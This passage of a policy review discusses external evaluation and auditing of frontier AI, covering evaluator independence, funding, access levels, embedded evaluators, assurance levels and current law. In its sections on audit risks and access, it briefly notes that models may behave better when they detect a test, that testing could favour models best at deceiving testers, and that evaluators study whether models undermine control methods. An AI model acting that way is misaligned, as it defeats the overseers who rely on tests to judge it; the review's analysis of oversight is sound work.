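The authors do not say how much each criterion should count. Two officials could therefore both follow the paper and disagree about who should build the uplift study. One who expects a powerful new model within weeks might put speed first and ask the company, while one who is more worried about a biased result might ask an AISI. In the main text, the authors leave this choice to decision-makers, depending on how urgent they consider the evaluation and how highly they rank the risk, but the appendix recommends third parties and perhaps company mandates.

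Thurnherr and colleagues say that they intended to make such decisions more systematic, not to provide a "sufficiently detailed algorithm". That is reasonable because, as they acknowledge, researchers have not studied the scale of particular AI risks well enough to rank them. They also acknowledge that countries differ in their budgets, expertise and secrecy rules. They suggest that countries could specialise, with AISIs close to the leading companies building the tests that need deep access and perhaps running the most critical ones for other AISIs.

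The criteria at least require officials to give reasons that others can dispute. They are less useful when an AI company wants to build its own tests and a regulator wants someone else to build them, because each can cite a criterion in its favour.

### Building a market for evaluations

Deciding who should develop which evaluations is of little use if there are few developers to choose from. The paper therefore proposes twelve measures to bring more organisations into the field, improve their work and help public bodies oversee it. The authors expect competition to raise quality. They also worry that governments may cut AISIs' budgets, which would be dangerous if an AISI had become a "single point of failure".

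Some of the measures would make evaluations easier to build. The UK's AISI already publishes Inspect, a software tool for developing and running evaluations. The authors want more such tools, including some that check whether an evaluation works. They also propose grants and computing power for academics, and technical systems that let outsiders study a model without exposing a company's secrets.

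Shared standards would make results easier to compare. Public bodies could bring developers together to agree on good practice and how to document their work. They could also announce which evaluations they want, perhaps as a first step towards making them compulsory. But the authors warn that overconfident official guidance could discourage third parties from trying other approaches.

An evaluator that does not know what it may be liable for could feel pressure to accept an exploitative contract. The authors suggest clear public guidance and, in the short term, letting AISIs take on the liability. They also suggest accreditation, in which a public body would review an evaluator's internal governance and its compliance with standards. Accreditation would be an official endorsement, but evaluators could continue to work without it.

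Public bodies could also negotiate access to a company's models on an evaluator's behalf. The authors hope this would make evaluators less dependent on the companies and let officials see whether the contracts cover the right risks. However, it would not change who pays, so much of the dependence could remain.

Finally, governments could require AI companies to publish reports on their evaluations, with sensitive details removed, and to give public bodies a fuller version. They could also make companies register some internal safety tests in advance, so that officials know which tests are taking place. Reporting needs to improve. Gupta and colleagues cite a review that used a reporting standard called STREAM and found that no company's model report met all the criteria for chemical and biological tests.

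Thurnherr and colleagues think quick grants and help with liability make sense only for the "next 2-4 years", which from January 2025 means until between 2027 and 2029. Once the field is more active, they think governments should concentrate on overseeing the main organisations and rewarding good work.

A year into that period, the field was still small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes private evaluators as typically non-profits with a narrow speciality, based in the United States and the United Kingdom. The AI Evaluator Forum, founded in December 2025, lets them coordinate on shared standards.

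The authors do not explain how a government would know that the field could manage without subsidy. Grant-funded non-profits will not become a market when the grants stop unless someone else is willing to pay for evaluations. Compulsory testing could create paying customers, but they would be the AI companies. Evaluators would then again depend on the firms they judge, unless a public body controlled the money or chose the evaluator.

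## Can outside auditors be independent and see enough?

Sharkey and colleagues do not settle who should carry out audits, but they want AI companies to have both internal and external auditors. Thurnherr and colleagues favour a varied market of third-party evaluators under public oversight. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (November 2023) makes a fuller case for external auditors. Ní Ghuidhir gave feedback on it but is not one of its authors.

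Apollo argued that internal auditors may go easy on the colleagues whose product they are reviewing to avoid slowing them down, even in a well-meaning company. External auditors have less reason to do so. Those who work with several companies can also compare them and alert a regulator when one company has a much weaker safety culture. A second audit may catch what the first missed, as long as the two don't share blind spots.

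Apollo also admitted audits could do more harm than good if they created false confidence. A company might use a favourable audit as publicity, which Apollo called "safety-washing", or as a legal shield after an accident. Developers might train their models to pass the tests. Even without such training, releasing only the models that pass could favour those best at deceiving testers. Apollo thought a wide range of tests would reduce this last problem but never remove it.

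### Who pays the auditor

Thurnherr and colleagues' warning about evaluators who depend on AI companies applies to Apollo, which employed Ní Ghuidhir at the time. They name Apollo as an example of a third-party evaluator. Apollo had raised much the same concern about its own field in 2023. There are only a few leading developers, so an auditor that offends one may lose a large part of its income. Apollo compared this to financial auditing before the 2008 crisis and thought regulators could largely solve the problem by choosing the auditors themselves.

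Companies still choose their evaluators, so evaluators rely on their own rules to stay independent. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out Apollo Research's rules. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the outcome of its work, and separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it. Apollo also turns down work that would misrepresent its research, and generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market price.

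The rule on payment removes the crudest incentive, but an evaluator may still fear that an unwelcome finding will lose it the next contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* also makes this point. Working unpaid would not solve the problem, because the evaluator would still need access to the model, which the company can withdraw. Charities or taxpayers would also end up paying for the company's testing.

Apollo's business has also changed. It used to describe itself as a non-profit. According to Apollo Research's *Our blog*, it announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company that commits itself to a public purpose. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes its new product, Watcher, which monitors AI coding agents and can block them when they misbehave. The same update ranks evaluations second among Apollo's research priorities,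 behind studying how deceptive behaviour arises in future models. In 2025, Apollo had run evaluations for all the major AI companies, according to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*.

The four published rules do not mention product sales. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and others signed a stricter standard, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Apollo would fail this condition if one of those companies became a large Watcher customer. Apollo could also be biased toward overstating risks, because alarm about misbehaving agents helps sell monitoring software.

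Financial auditors face limits on the share of their annual fees that can come from one client, often 10% or 15%. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that AI auditors may struggle to stay within these limits because they have so few potential clients. It calls for progress by the end of 2026 towards ways of paying auditors that do not make them depend on the companies they audit. In the meantime, evaluators could publish the share of their income from each client. A more direct test of independence would be for a public body to pay a second evaluator to assess the same model with the same access, then compare the two reports.

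### Public inspectors or a private market

Government inspectors do not need to please a client, but they may lack staff and skills. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) looked at how nine existing auditing systems handle this. Thurnherr and colleagues later adapted the paper's framework. Robert Trager co-wrote both papers, and Stein and colleagues thank Ní Ghuidhir for feedback.

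Eight of the cases are American, including aviation, medical software, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. The ninth is the European Union's system for large online platforms. For each, they recorded who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. In aviation, public bodies do much of all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies check the auditors.

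Public bodies tended to do more where an audit was "critical". By this Stein and colleagues mean that the risks are uncertain, outsiders could suffer serious harm, a company's claims are expensive to verify, or the information is sensitive. They turned the pattern into a three-step procedure:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. The more critical it is, the more important it is to have a public body or an auditor that the public body appoints.
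2. Work out who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could acquire them efficiently. A large number of audits favours private firms.
3. Choose the type of auditor that best fits both answers.

For advanced AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms could audit companies' governance and security and run simpler tests, under public oversight. The public body might need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States.

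This recommendation depends heavily on how dangerous AI turns out to be. Stein and colleagues scored each industry from 1 to 3 on several factors, including the four above and market concentration. Company accounts averaged 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66, while advanced AI could fall anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86. Someone who doubts the catastrophic risks could therefore use the same procedure to justify a mostly private system.

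The case studies also describe how industries divide the work, but they don't measure which divisions keep people safe. Aviation has heavy public involvement, yet *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about regulators who let a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. The paper, whose authors include Trager and two Apollo staff, favors private auditors for most of the work, with governments setting standards and punishing negligence. It argues that governments find it hard to recruit specialists and keep up with the technology, and that giving the job to the state would concentrate too much power. Even so, it says the most demanding audits would probably need government involvement.

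Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, gives private firms a larger role, in a proposal developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. A government would set the outcome it wanted, for example that a model must not make it easier to build a biological weapon than it is with existing tools. It would then license several private "regulatory service providers" to work out the technical requirements and check that companies met them. Every AI company would have to sign up with one. Competition would give the providers a reason to invest in better and cheaper testing.

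Companies would have a reason to pick the most lenient provider. Hadfield replies that a provider could lose its licence, and therefore all its customers, if it failed to achieve the outcomes the government set. This is persuasive where failures are frequent and easy to count, as with self-driving car accidents, but much less so for biological weapons. Even the largest laboratory trial of novices was too small to settle whether language models helped them, so a government might not find out that a provider had failed until after a disaster. Hadfield accepts that this system depends entirely on the government's capacity to regulate the providers.

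Auditors need standards, and these go out of date quickly. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue that fixed standards can do harm, because inconsistent and outdated rules multiply while companies ignore them. ChatGPT gained a new underlying model and the ability to handle images in less than a year, so a standard written for the first version would soon have been inadequate. They propose a permanent board that would keep revising audit methods and would cover a company's development process and safety culture as well as its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar body with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

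Part of this disagreement is about whether AISIs can recruit enough specialists, which governments can test. If AISIs hire and keep the hundreds that Stein and colleagues have in mind, the main practical argument for leaving the deepest tests to private firms becomes much weaker.

### How much an auditor needs to see

An independent auditor is of little use without enough access. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Such access protects the company's trade secrets, costs relatively little, and allows the same test to be used on systems built in different ways. The results are also clearly evidence about the system itself.

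Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical test. The auditor begins with a presumption, for instance that the company has obeyed the law, and looks for evidence strong enough to overturn it. The law determines the presumption, and therefore who bears the burden of proof. The auditor needs enough access to gather the evidence. Black-box tests cannot reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, so Cen and Alur accept that auditors will often need more than black-box access.

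Apollo Research thinks black-box access is inadequate for its own subject, deception. It contributed to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) and made a more detailed case with AVERI, an auditing organisation, in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). Because models may behave better when they detect a test, Apollo wants evaluators to see a model's unedited reasoning and its internal activity while it produces an answer. It also wants them to be able to train the model further and test versions with fewer safeguards. Apollo thinks outside evaluators should get the equivalent of any kind of access a company's own testers have, unless the company can show that the evaluators do not need it.

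The two positions are closer than they look, because Cen and Alur set a minimum for all AI audits, including checks for bias in hiring software, where the outputs may be all that matters. Apollo is trying to establish whether a model's good behaviour is genuine, which outputs alone cannot show.

Deeper access is risky because an auditor could leak a company's secrets or become a target for spies. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, consulted 39 experts and produced a matrix that matches types of access to their risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests having auditors work on company premises or on secured computers. Anthropic and the UK's AISI have tried a system that protects both the model and the evaluator's questions, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

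In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies went further and promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes. These "embedded" evaluators would work inside the company during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that testing only the finished model is not enough, because some of the worst failures could happen while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and because much of the risk depends on the company's own controls.

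OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Under one, six Apollo Research staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that their access has defined limits, which Apollo may explain publicly. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The agreements are also more modest than what GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends, which is continuous assessment with public reports at least every quarter.

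Embedding evaluators in a company may improve their access but make them somewhat less independent. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for months could come under the same social pressure as internal auditors. The pilot should at least provide some evidence on access. If Apollo's team finds serious problems that earlier outside tests of the same models missed, the case for deeper access will be much stronger.

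### Gaps in current assessments and the four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes the shortcomings of outside evaluations at the end of 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Companies sometimes did not name their evaluators, and the contracts were usually confidential. Most assessments were done only once, although companies often updated their systems afterwards without inviting the evaluators back. Evaluators concentrated on models and paid little attention to how companies made decisions or controlled their internal systems.

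In these conditions, an auditor's finding that a company's main product is well protected could be correct but misleading, because staff might be using a more dangerous version internally. The authors want auditors to assess the whole company, and they propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Their cost estimates and expected dates are from January 2026, and they call the cost estimates very uncertain.

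| Level | Time and access | What the audit could detect | Estimated cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| 2 | Months; partial access to internals, extensive documents, staff interviews | Careless practice, selective reporting of results | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
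| 3 | Several years; full access to models and company decisions | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous; also hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate, well-resourced deception | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

At level 1, auditors mostly take the company's word for anything they cannot test. The authors count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits to reach this level. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their dates for reaching the higher levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

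The levels make it harder for a company to present a three-week test as proof that it is safe. But the cheapest audits would exclude some important evidence. The laboratory trial of novices cost more than three times the top estimate for a level 1 audit, so a level 1 auditor would have to rely on quicker tests or other people's research.

### Who has to act on a bad result

Some campaigners who want governments to ban superintelligence think outside evaluation is harmful. They argue that it helps only if the law stops companies from building or releasing dangerous models, and that evaluators have drawn talent and money away from the campaign for such laws. They also object that evaluation lets a company carry on until somebody shows that its model is dangerous, when the company should have to show that the model is safe.

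Sharkey and colleagues accept much of the first argument, since they too insist on enforceable plans for acting on bad results. Apollo's stated assumptions for its work also include regulations that require such action. The objection about the burden of proof applies better to current practice than to the 2023 framework, which includes advance approval for the riskiest training runs.

Defenders of evaluation reply that legislators find it easier to require a test that already exists, so voluntary work now prepares the way for law. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives some evidence that this work also helps in the meantime, reporting that the UK's AISI and its American counterpart found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. But those developers chose to cooperate, and voluntary evaluation will face a harder test when an outside evaluator objects to a release and the company wants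 to go ahead.

Some laws already require independent audits of narrower systems. Cen and Alur list a New York City law on hiring software and the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers the largest online platforms. For the most advanced models, the requirements are weaker:

- **European Union:** The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits companies to state-of-the-art evaluations of the most serious risks. It also calls for independent external evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator. Signing the Code is voluntary, although it is a way of showing compliance with the EU's AI Act.
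- **United Kingdom:** The AISI tests models before release, but companies were taking part in such assessments voluntarily at the end of 2025.
- **United States:** California's Senate Bill 53 makes large developers explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, without obliging them to use any.

A draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress became public in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, so it would lack the main safeguard in Hadfield's scheme, the threat of losing one. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would put the burden of proof on the state, the reverse of what Sharkey and colleagues proposed for the riskiest training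 runs.
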